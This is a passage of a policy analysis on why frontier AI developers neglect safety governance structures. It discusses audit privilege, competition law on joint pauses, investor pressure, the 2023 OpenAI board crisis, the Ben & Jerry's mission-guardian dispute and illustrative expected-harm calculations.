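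Sharing an audit report widely can destroy its legal protection, especially if the company gives it to outsiders. Cautious lawyers may therefore hire the auditor themselves, restrict copies to a few executives and tell everyone else not to discuss the findings in writing. These precautions may be sensible preparation for a lawsuit, but they defeat much of the purpose of a safety audit. The engineers who could fix a problem may never read the report, and customers and regulators cannot check it.

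Even when lawyers oversee an audit, the report may not be protected from disclosure in court. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had overseen the report, but the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned something similar for business reasons anyway. Capital One had also given it to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. There is no well-documented dispute of this kind over a frontier developer's safety audit, but a routine check before every release would have an equally obvious business purpose.

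Keeping an audit secret also makes it less useful as a defence, because a company generally can't cite a thorough audit in court as proof of its diligence while refusing to let the other side read it. A better approach is to write a factual report for engineers and directors and a separate, confidential legal memo about what the findings mean for the company's liability. People who sue can still obtain the factual report, but the company can at least act on it.

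### Agreements among rivals

The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output, and they weigh the benefits and harms of most others. If two developers agreed to hold back their best models for six months, a customer could argue that they had limited output.

Such an agreement could be illegal even if the developers meant well. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down a professional engineers' rule against competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a rather similar argument.

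*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) seems to go too far in concluding that developers need an intermediary because even exchanging safety information could expose them to competition claims. In 2014, the American competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Developers already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Amazon says it exchanges information there about patterns of misuse, and Anthropic's 2025 framework mentions sharing evidence of capabilities that could help someone build weapons. Companies can also develop technical standards together if they don't use them to shut out competitors, and they can jointly lobby for a law that would slow them all down.

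Competition law is a more serious obstacle to a private agreement to pause. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing down, but only if other leading developers, including those in China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Without government involvement, a joint pause like this is probably the kind of safety agreement most exposed to a legal challenge.

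However, competition law can't explain why a developer has no chief risk officer, internal auditors or whistleblowing policy, because developers can adopt these without their rivals' agreement. They can also let in outside evaluators on their own. According to thezvi, Anthropic plans to accept embedded outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but treats other steps to slow development as a matter for the whole industry.

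### Legal caution, cost or secrecy

Legal caution is hard to distinguish from two simpler motives, saving money and keeping secrets, because all three discourage audits and detailed commitments. But they differ in which checks they discourage most.

The expense of setting up governance checks does not seem to be the main obstacle to adopting them. A risk officer and a board committee cost almost nothing compared with training a frontier model, yet they are among the checks with the lowest scores. The richest companies do not consistently score higher either. Google DeepMind and Meta scored below the median for governance, while Naver came close to it. A company loses more money when someone uses an effective check to delay a model, and that could make executives reluctant to give anyone that power.

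The wish to keep information from rivals explains some of AI developers' silence well, but it is a poor explanation for vague descriptions of who makes decisions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates how much developers disclose about their models. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), although the researchers also changed the criteria and added companies. Developers now disclose less about training data and computing power, which rivals would like to know about, but also about how people use their models after release. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that could review its decisions, though rivals probably had little to gain from the names. It now mentions only an "appropriate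 governance function".

Fear of liability is the explanation that best fits the wording of the frameworks. It would lead companies to replace "will" with "may", drop numerical thresholds and limit outside reviews to procedure, and some have done each of these. But a company that just wanted to stay free to change its plans would do the same. There is also little direct evidence, mainly remarks by unnamed participants in the 2023 workshop.

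Liability is a much weaker explanation for the lack of risk officers and board committees. Neither requires a public promise, and Delaware law gives directors a reason to have both. One possible exception is the chief risk officer, who could be sued personally for ignoring warnings because a Delaware court extended the duty of oversight to executives in a 2023 case about McDonald's. But other executives already have this duty for the areas they run, so leaving the post empty doesn't remove it.

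Ball's main proposal would help test whether liability deters developers from accepting outside audits. Developers could volunteer for inspection by government-authorised private bodies, and in return they would be protected from ordinary claims for damages over customers' misuse of their models. If developers that had refused outside audits rushed to join, liability would look like a real obstacle. If they stayed away despite this protection, it would be more likely that they don't want anyone else to have a say over their releases.

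## How investors, employees and rivals discourage adoption

Some developers know about safety governance designs and could easily adopt them, but decide not to. Any design that lets a guardian sacrifice profit tends to raise the cost of capital, staff and computing power, and a frontier developer needs enormous amounts of all three.

### What a guardian costs

Venture investors usually get some say over when a start-up sells itself and to whom, which lets them block a sale at too low a price or force a sale if the company is failing. If a guardian can veto buyers who seem reckless, investors lose part of that protection, and Weiss expects them to ask for a lower share price in return. The existing owners of a developer raising $10 billion would give up 20% of the company if investors valued it at $40 billion before the round, but 25% if the guardian's veto lowered that valuation to $30 billion.

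Founders may also put less into a company if someone can dismiss them over a debatable safety judgement. Employees can join a rival that doesn't cap the value of its shares, or stay and ask for higher salaries.

Venture capitalists usually advise innovating on the product but not on the structure of the business, according to TIME. In May 2025, when OpenAI decided to keep its nonprofit in control, Altman made the milder point that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company" (Fortune, 2025).

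How much an unusual structure disadvantages a company depends on the company's bargaining power. Weiss notes that OpenAI began with an exceptional concentration of talent and that Anthropic's early funding rounds were ten to twenty times the normal size, so investors accepted terms they might have refused elsewhere. But as OpenAI needed more money, its investors reportedly pressed harder for changes. Better models have generally cost more to train, so a developer's structure may come under the most pressure when its models are most dangerous.

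### How a profit cap can backfire

OpenAI capped investors' returns partly to weaken their motive for putting profit ahead of safety. Weiss gives an example in which a cap does the opposite. Two people each own half of a start-up that will be worth $100 million when they sell it, and each can veto safety decisions. Only one owner's payout is capped, with any excess going to a nonprofit.

The managers propose a safety feature. It has a 50% chance of raising the sale price to $120 million, for instance by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because it costs more than it saves. The expected price, in millions of dollars, is:

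0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 90 = 105

The uncapped owner's expected payout rises from $50 million to $52.5 million, so she supports the feature. The table shows the capped owner's payout, in millions of dollars, under three caps.

| Cap | Without the feature | If the price falls to 90 | If the price rises to 120 | Expected payout with the feature | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
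| 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 47.5 | −2.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 45 | 60 | 52.5 | +2.5 |

With a $50 million cap, he bears half of any loss, while the nonprofit receives his half of any gain. He will therefore veto a feature that makes the company more valuable and the public safer, unless he cares enough about the public to accept an expected loss of $2.5 million. Any cap between $45 million and $55 million gives him a reason to object. A cap below $45 million leaves him financially indifferent, so even a slight concern for the public would lead him to approve the feature.

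However, this result depends on the feature making the sale price less certain, and many safety measures make it more certain. Suppose the start-up would otherwise sell for either $130 million or $70 million, with equal probability, and longer testing would guarantee $98 million. The uncapped owner would oppose the testing because her expected payout would fall from $50 million to $49 million. The other owner, whose payout is capped at $50 million, would support it because his expected payout would rise from $42.5 million to $49 million. Delaying a frontier model to avoid a ruinous accident seems closer to this case than to Weiss's. A cap can therefore work as OpenAI intended, but setting one that works for every decision is hard.

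Caps also have little effect on investors who want something other than a financial return. Weiss cites figures showing that deals with corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% gave financial returns priority over strategic aims such as early access to technology. A cap may drive away ordinary venture funds while barely changing the incentives of a company like Microsoft, which can also profit by selling computing power to the start-up.

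### OpenAI's board against its staff and investors

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had full formal control of the business and apparently no duty to protect its investors. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Sam Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three from outside were AI researcher Helen Toner, former Facebook executive Adam D'Angelo, and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation.

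At noon on 17 November, every director except Brockman joined a video call in which the board told Altman that it was dismissing him as chief executive and removing him from the board. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and made Mira Murati, the technology chief, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. According to the press reports that Fried and Reiter cite, some directors thought Altman was rushing products to market and hiding things from them. They had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

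Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI's business but got only a few minutes' warning before the board fired Sam Altman. It publicly said it remained committed to OpenAI but privately pressed the board to bring him back, as did the venture firm Thrive Capital and other investors. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that they couldn't have a duty to let the company collapse. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

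On 19 November, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. The four remaining directors told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there with colleagues from OpenAI. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever also signed and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Meanwhile, investors were considering whether to value their holdings at zero.

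Five days after dismissing Altman, the board gave in and reinstated him as chief executive. By Weiss's count, three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats, and only D'Angelo stayed. TIME says two of three resigned, presumably leaving out Sutskever because he had changed sides. No court order or shareholder vote forced the reinstatement, and the directors could legally have refused, but they would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

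Directors who want to protect the public may still give in to this kind of threat. In another of Weiss's examples, a product would benefit society by 5 units, or by 15 if the company first added a safety feature. An investor threatens to cut off funding, which would close the company, unless it releases the product immediately. A director who only wants what is best for society will agree, because 5 is better than the 0 society would get if the company closed.

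If the product would instead do 5 units of harm without the feature and 5 units of good with it, the guardian would let the company close, and society would lose the safer version. Only a guardian who rejected any compromise on safety could hold out in the first case, and Weiss thinks such a guardian would serve society badly. OpenAI's directors had even less leverage than the guardian. If they had held out, much of the work would probably have continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no control.

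### Employees and suppliers who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses the crisis to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic had protected themselves from the wrong people. Its title comes from the professors Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that public companies gradually abandon their social commitments because boards fear takeovers and believe they must maximise shareholders' wealth. OpenAI and Anthropic limited shareholders' power but gave large stakes to employees and suppliers they could not do without, whom the note calls "superstakeholders".

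Employees who depend on a salary usually prefer a stable employer, and suppliers prefer a customer that will keep paying its bills. Owning shares with a large claim on future profits gives both more reason to support a risky but lucrative strategy. They also have more power than ordinary shareholders, who can sell their shares but cannot take away the company's researchers or servers.

OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. In February 2024, three months after the crisis, Thrive Capital bought employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft reportedly made a substantial part of its investment in cloud computing credits, and Altman once said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

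Start-ups offer shares because they have little cash and banks seldom lend to them. The note suggests tying employees' share awards to safety targets. An outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, would judge whether the company had met them. But these awards typically pay out after three years, and some harms could take much longer to appear. The note also suggests bonds that a company would not have to repay if it met its social goals, or that would turn into shares if it abandoned its mission. The company could use the money to pay staff in cash, though, according to the note, probably too few investors would buy such bonds.

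The crisis is strong evidence that staff and a major supplier can defeat a board with full formal control, but much weaker evidence that their shares motivated them. Employees may have trusted Altman or resented directors who had explained very little, and Microsoft's offer made signing the letter less risky. The note's account is explicitly speculative. The board also accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of releasing an unsafe model, so the staff never faced a clear choice between safety and money.

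The crisis made investors and customers warier of other unusual governance structures. TIME reports that they anxiously asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it couldn't.

By the time Anthropic went public in 2026, its strategic partners mostly held non-voting shares, and its employees could vote on only a narrow set of issues, according to International Business Times. This limits their formal power, but Microsoft pressured OpenAI's board without relying on votes.

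Anthropic also depends heavily on its suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that it has agreed to spend at least $110 billion by 2036 with Amazon, one of its main shareholders. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, a direct rival. According to The Tech Portal, its purchase and lease commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that total is due within a year. The chip and cloud companies AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares alongside the public offering.

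A long pause would be very expensive, because Anthropic would presumably still have to pay most of these bills while earning less. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, almost twice its commitments for the next year, so it could afford a pause of some months even if its suppliers and shareholders objected.

### Why no developer wants to go first

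A developer that has persuaded its investors and staff to accept a safer governance structure still has to worry about rivals. The table gives made-up values for what two competing companies would gain, depending on whether each adopts a structure that sometimes stops it from releasing profitable models.

| | Company B adopts | Company B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A adopts** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
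| **Company A does not adopt** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B adopts the structure, A gets 10 by refusing and 8 by adopting. If B refuses, A gets 5 by refusing and 2 by adopting. A is therefore better off refusing in either case, and the same is true of B. So both refuse and get 5 each, although they would get 8 each if both adopted.

Unlike the problem in the example of companies choosing between standard terms, this one doesn't go away once enough companies have switched, because each could gain 2 by dropping the structure even if both had adopted it. An agreement would help only if each company could check that the other was keeping to it. A regulator could also solve the problem by setting a penalty of more than 3 for companies without the structure, because adopting it would then be the better choice whatever the other company did.

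The most questionable number in the table is the 2 for a company that adopts the structure alone. It rests on the assumption that customers leave when the company holds back a model and that few of them return. If a reputation for safety brought an adopter extra business worth more than 3, adopting would be the better choice even when the rival refused.

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two developers will do the public little good because "unguarded" companies will rush to take the profitable opportunities that "guarded" ones give up. This is persuasive when rivals already have similar models. But if the cautious developer is six months ahead, the public gains some time to prepare before anyone else can release an equally capable model. Fried and Reiter don't try to measure how quickly rivals would step in, so their claim is more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

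### Two developers that loosened their commitments

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. According to The Decoder, an outsider therefore had to assess its effect on society and the environment every year, and xAI had to publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing a CNBC investigation, reports that xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI, which he accused of betraying its nonprofit mission.

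Investors may have wanted xAI to make the change, but there is little evidence that they did. Farrell Fritz, a law firm writing about xAI's structure, missed the change and wondered whether xAI's later investors had overlooked the risks of the form. If even the law firm was unaware of the change, the status probably wasn't a major issue for people buying xAI's shares. It is at least as plausible that xAI wanted to avoid the annual assessment. The case therefore mainly shows how easily a company can drop a weak commitment.

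Competition played a clearer part at Anthropic. In February 2026, the company removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the two-company table fairly well, because a developer that pauses loses little ground when rivals are far behind and a great deal when they are close. Anthropic kept its Long-Term Benefit Trust when it made this change, so a developer can retain an unusual structure and still drop a promise that would put it at a disadvantage.

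Anthropic warns in its 2026 prospectus that competitive pressure could draw it away from its mission, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. On thezvi's reading, the company expects to lose to rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

On the day the shares began trading, however, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He may well mean it, but his statement doesn't restore the old pledge, and the February change is better evidence of how Anthropic behaves when a promise becomes hard to keep.

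### Whether safety can attract money

Some people think safety governance can bring commercial benefits that offset its costs. Farrell Fritz says benefit status helps AI start-ups compete for employees and investors who share their values. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its mission helps it attract talented people. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI in May 2024 after complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month.

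Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 is the largest test so far. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the offer price was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic also increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to about 980 million. It raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, while SpaceX's had opened 11% above theirs.

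Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though they would have almost no say in running the company. A critical Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), warned them that they would have to trust the seven founders to do the right thing. OpenAI had also raised $122 billion in March while its nonprofit controlled it. These cases make it hard to argue that a mission guardian necessarily prevents a frontier developer from raising money.

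It is much harder to show that the structure helped. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and investors would probably have wanted a stake under almost any structure. SpaceX, which had no comparable trust, also raised a record sum while leaving control with Musk. Investors in both companies may simply have been willing to give up control for a share of a fast-growing business. To isolate the trust's effect, we would need to compare Anthropic with a similar company that has no trust, and no such company exists.

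OpenAI's fundraising also suggests that investors care more about some restrictions than others. The March round came after OpenAI had removed the caps on investors' returns, but while the nonprofit still chose the board. Investors seem more willing to accept a nonprofit that might one day cost them money than a cap that would definitely limit their gains. They may become less willing if a body with that power blocks a lucrative model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made this point before Anthropic's listing, saying that the real test would come once the public benefit became costly, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

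Smaller developers can learn little from either company's success. Weiss says venture investors typically meet dozens of start-ups for each one they fund, and may reject a company whose legal form looks troublesome without examining it. A founder without Anthropic's reputation could lose an investor this way without learning why.

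## Whether the neglected structures are in fact safer

Developers may avoid safety governance designs because they would not make anyone safer. If so, there is much less neglect to explain. This objection differs from the one about cost, because a guardian who blocks a dangerous model may be bad for shareholders but very good for everyone else. The test is whether guardians would protect the public better than ordinary directors do.

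### Why guardians might make things worse

Fried and Reiter make the most developed case for doubting that the neglected structures are safer. They think a company that appoints mission guardians must believe that it should serve society as well as its investors, that directors chosen by investors can't be trusted to do this, and that guardians can. They mainly dispute the last of these beliefs.

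Fried and Reiter start with accountability, calling guardians "agents without principals". Shareholders can replace an ordinary director who performs badly, but guardians choose their own successors, and at some companies investors can't remove them. Guardians may owe legal duties to the company, but those duties don't stop them from putting the mission ahead of profit.

A company can tie a manager's pay to its share price, but nobody can measure how much a guardian's decision advanced the mission of benefiting humanity. If a guardian delays a model for six months and no disaster follows, the delay may have prevented one, or the model may have been harmless all along. The company therefore can't sensibly reward or punish the guardian for the delay.

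Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can do too little or too much. The usual criticism is that they may do too little, because they gain nothing by resisting investors, founders and staff. They may also do too much, because nobody can easily stop them from spending other people's money on a bad idea. In the worst case, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", guardians harm investors and also set back their own mission.

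The premises seem mostly right. "Answerable to nobody" is a little strong for OpenAI, where the attorneys general can intervene if the nonprofit neglects its mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, means or political clout to do it well. The conclusion is weaker. Ordinary directors have a measurable target, but it is profit, which leaves out most harm to outsiders, so showing that guardians are unreliable doesn't show that they are worse than directors who reliably pursue profit. Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether society is better off with guardians whom OpenAI's investors can't remove.

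### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Their main evidence comes from the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, which Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded in Vermont in 1978 and ran for both profit and social causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it.

To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with a board it didn't control. Nine of the 11 seats went to independent directors. These were initially the members of the old board, and they chose their own colleagues and successors. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive, and controlled finance and operations. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could stop the chief executive from using the trademark in ways the board reasonably thought would damage that integrity.

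For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. In 2008, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by the board's account Unilever gave way.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. Avi Zinger had held a licence to make and sell the ice cream there since the late 1980s, and the licence also covered territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Activists began pressing the board around 2014 to end sales in that territory. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the conflict, and in July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. But Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel.

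On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had the company add that it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had wanted a statement without that promise, and publicly accused Unilever of violating the 2000 agreement.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. One of these funds, in New York, held $111 million of its shares. Zinger sued, as did some of Unilever's investors. Fried and Reiter say Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it also published disappointing results at about that time. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when many other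 things could have moved the price. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but the Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite links this to a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. The dispute clearly hurt Unilever, but neither figure separates its effect from other causes.

In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the Israeli business outright, including the brand's Hebrew name and the right to register an Arabic one. Before the dispute, he had needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his licence. Now he could sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, which was the opposite of what the board wanted. The board sued Unilever the next month, so it evidently saw the transfer as a defeat.

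The directors did win something for their cause in a settlement that December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million in two instalments to humanitarian and human rights groups, which Mittal would choose in consultation with Unilever. It also agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and the two sides later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. They soon disagreed about these promises too, and the board sued again in November 2024.

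Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company at the end of 2025. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that removed Mittal and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

Fried disclosed that he had served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He and Reiter also rely a good deal on Unilever's court filings, although they also cite the board's. The description of the directors as reckless depends partly on whose side one takes, but the main facts do not.

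The case is evidence against dividing control badly as well as against guardians. The board had enough power to start a fight over the Israeli licence, but Unilever held the assets and could give them to Zinger. Fried and Reiter also argue that the decision fell outside the board's mission, which concerned matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and ingredients, and which the company's charter described as nonpartisan. If they are right, the guardians exceeded even a fairly specific mission. An AI developer's mission to benefit humanity is much broader, so its guardians could use it to justify almost anything.

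### How much the cases can show

Fried and Reiter's argument is based on very few cases. Anthropic designed its trust with a failsafe, so only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI gave guardians full protection from investors. Both had a public crisis, which at OpenAI was the failed attempt to dismiss Altman.

Ben & Jerry's had guardians for about 25 years, and OpenAI's business has had them for about seven. Both arrangements failed, but two crises in about 32 years is roughly one every 16 years. Whether that is a lot depends on how often ordinary boards fail, and Fried and Reiter give no comparable figure.

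Ordinary boards fail too, and the listeria deaths behind *Marchand v. Barnhill* were far worse than anything that happened at Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter doubt that either of the two crises they study would have happened under directors accountable to investors. They are probably right, but a board that never confronts its chief executive avoids such crises even when a confrontation would have done some good.

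Guardians' failures are also much easier to see than their successes. The dispute over the Waterbury factory is public largely because the board described it in a lawsuit 14 years later. The delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested became public only through Musk's lawsuit. If guardians mostly succeed by getting managers to back down in private, a list of public crises will make them look worse than they are. It is equally possible that few such private successes exist.

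The OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman is weak evidence that the power to dismiss is useless. A chief executive who knows that the board might try to dismiss him may tell it more, even if he expects to keep his job. But Fried told Gioino that the attempt seems to have made OpenAI less safe, since Altman stayed while the directors and several researchers who worried most about safety left. This is also plausible, but to know the attempt's net effect, we would need to know what Altman would have done under a board that never challenged him, and what the researchers achieved elsewhere.

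Fried and Reiter don't expect OpenAI's guardians to repeat the episode soon. The people who chose the new directors presumably wanted them to behave differently, and rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would now do less for the public. Fried and Reiter worry more about the long run, because Ben & Jerry's first directors were quiet and nobody in 2000 could have foreseen what their successors would do. They expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy Anthropic's failsafe, which would limit the damage from guardians who do too much but would also make guardians more likely to do too little.

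### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk don't settle the matter

Supporters of guardians could point to much older companies controlled by people whom investors didn't choose. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey and appoints all its directors. In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors at the drug company Novo Nordisk. Both companies have outside investors, and neither has had a crisis like the one at Ben & Jerry's.

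Fried and Reiter explain the difference with a distinction from Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026). Some nonprofits control an "income-generating for-profit" to earn money for their good works, while others control a "socially-oriented for-profit" to make the business itself behave well.

Hershey is clearly an income-generating business. Its trust uses the company's profits to support a school, so trustees who let the directors sacrifice profit for some other cause would breach their duty. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four purposes. One is to give the company a stable base, which it achieves just by keeping control. The other three require the company to keep making money, because they are to fund medical research, support diabetes hospitals, and pay for scientific, humanitarian and social work.

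Suppose a nonprofit controlled an AI developer with a model that would earn $5 billion but might help criminals attack hospitals. If the nonprofit existed to fund research, it would have a strong reason to release the model, since the money would pay for a great deal of research. A nonprofit that existed to make AI safe might have to withhold the model and give up the $5 billion. Hershey and Novo Nordisk show that self-appointed controllers can run large companies for a long time without wrecking them, but those controllers have seldom had to make such a choice.

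OpenAI doesn't fit fully into either category. Its foundation has a mission to fulfil, but it also owns a large stake in the business and can spend the proceeds on causes its directors favour. Fried and Reiter think the stake may make the directors less willing to sacrifice profit. The more the foundation depends on that income, the more OpenAI should resemble Hershey, with less risk of a crisis but also less protection for the public.

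### Whether guardians are too weak to help

Weiss makes nearly the opposite criticism, that guardians with full formal control may still lack real power. He emphasizes that venture capitalists invest in stages. A start-up short of cash needs its existing investors to support the next round, and if they refuse, other investors may suspect a problem. An investor can therefore demand an early release without holding a board seat. A founder whom investors consider irreplaceable can do much the same by threatening to leave.

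This is a good reason not to judge a structure by its voting rights alone, but formal control still has value. Even in Weiss's example of an investor who threatens to cut off funding, the guardian never releases a product that does more harm than good, whereas directors who cared only about profit would. Investors' leverage also depends on how badly the company needs their money, so a developer with large reserves can resist for longer.

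Weiss also objects that guardians may lack expertise. He distinguishes conflict costs, the harm directors do because their interests differ from society's, from competence costs, the harm they do by misjudging a product. Removing guardians' financial interest in the company lowers conflict costs but not competence costs, which may rise if guardians understand the technology less well than the founders they replace.

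How much this matters depends on the product. Weiss imagines an AI system that selects targets for nuclear missiles. Anyone can see that losing control of it would be a catastrophe, but judging how likely that is takes technical skill. A system that recommends music may be easy to understand while its effect on culture is hard to foresee. Founders should have the advantage with the missile system, but not with the music system. The gravest risks from frontier models seem closer to those of the missile system, which supports Weiss's objection.

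Guardians can ask founders for advice. If a founder correctly tells them that a feature is safe, they may suspect that he is thinking of his shares and block it anyway, but they have no obvious reason to doubt him if he warns them that a feature is dangerous. So guardians who listen to founders will probably err mostly by blocking safe products. That has a real downside, but it is better than mistakenly releasing a dangerous product when the harm could be irreversible.

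The gap in knowledge may also be smaller at a frontier developer than at the start-ups Weiss has in mind. He thinks founders' advantage is greatest before a product exists, when the idea is still mostly in their heads. A frontier developer has hundreds of people testing its models, and guardians can question these testers directly or hire outsiders to check their work. The guardians need enough expertise to ask good questions and recognise an evasive answer. OpenAI's foundation has a director with that expertise in Kolter, a professor of machine learning, but most of its other outside directors are known for their work in business, philanthropy or the military.

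### Symbolic guardians and symbolic companies

Some critics think these structures do little more than improve a company's image. In *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (2025), Levine-Schnur and Ofir examine companies that claim to combine profit with a public purpose. In *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), they argue that OpenAI's nonprofit supplied a good reputation and its business supplied the capital, but neither effectively constrained the other. They call the result "organizational opacity and symbolic ethics".

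The complaint about opacity is fair, because outsiders still know little about how OpenAI's nonprofit uses its powers. The claim that its control is only symbolic is less convincing, because OpenAI would have had little reason to propose ending control that meant nothing.

Critics find the same guardians both too weak and too dangerous, and both could be true at different times. Guardians whose main power is to dismiss the chief executive may put up with a lot for years and then do something drastic. If this is the problem, giving them smaller powers that they can use routinely, such as demanding information or a short delay, should help more than removing them.

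Critics make a similar complaint about the public benefit corporation (PBC). Fisch and Solomon, whom Fried and Reiter cite, doubt that the form can turn directors away from maximising shareholders' wealth. Weiss suggests that technology companies might like it partly because it appeals to younger customers and employees and might head off regulation, but a company could get both benefits without changing any of its decisions.

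However, Fried and Reiter point out that PBC directors can lawfully give profit a weight of only 20%, or sacrifice it openly and repeatedly, which would be much riskier for an ordinary board. So the critics are mostly right about companies whose investors choose the board, but less right about companies where guardians choose it.

### Comparing expected harm

To decide whether guardians are safer, we need to compare all the harm and good we expect under each structure, including the harm from an occasional crisis. In an example with invented numbers, a developer finishes 100 models. Five would each do the public 10 units of harm, and the other 95 would each do 1 unit of good.

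An ordinary board releases every safe model and stops only one of the harmful ones. Guardians stop four of the harmful models, but they also block ten safe ones by mistake and have a 20% chance of causing a crisis that costs the public 50 units. The expected results for the public are:

Ordinary board: 95 × 1 − 4 × 10 = 55

Guardians: 85 × 1 − 1 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = 65

The guardians score higher than the ordinary board despite their mistakes, and would do so unless the chance of a crisis rose above 40%. But if each harmful model did only 5 units of harm, the ordinary board would score 75 and the guardians 70. People may therefore disagree about guardians largely because they disagree about how dangerous frontier models are. Fairly error-prone guardians are worth accepting for someone who expects a bad release to be a catastrophe, but not for someone who expects only lawsuits and bad publicity.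 The guardians' advantage would also shrink if rivals released equally harmful models anyway.

Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for a real developer. Weiss relies on theory, and Fried and Reiter rely on two crises.

### Telling neglect from sensible avoidance

A structure may be rare because path dependence keeps developers from adopting it or because it isn't safer, so we can't infer the reason from low adoption alone.

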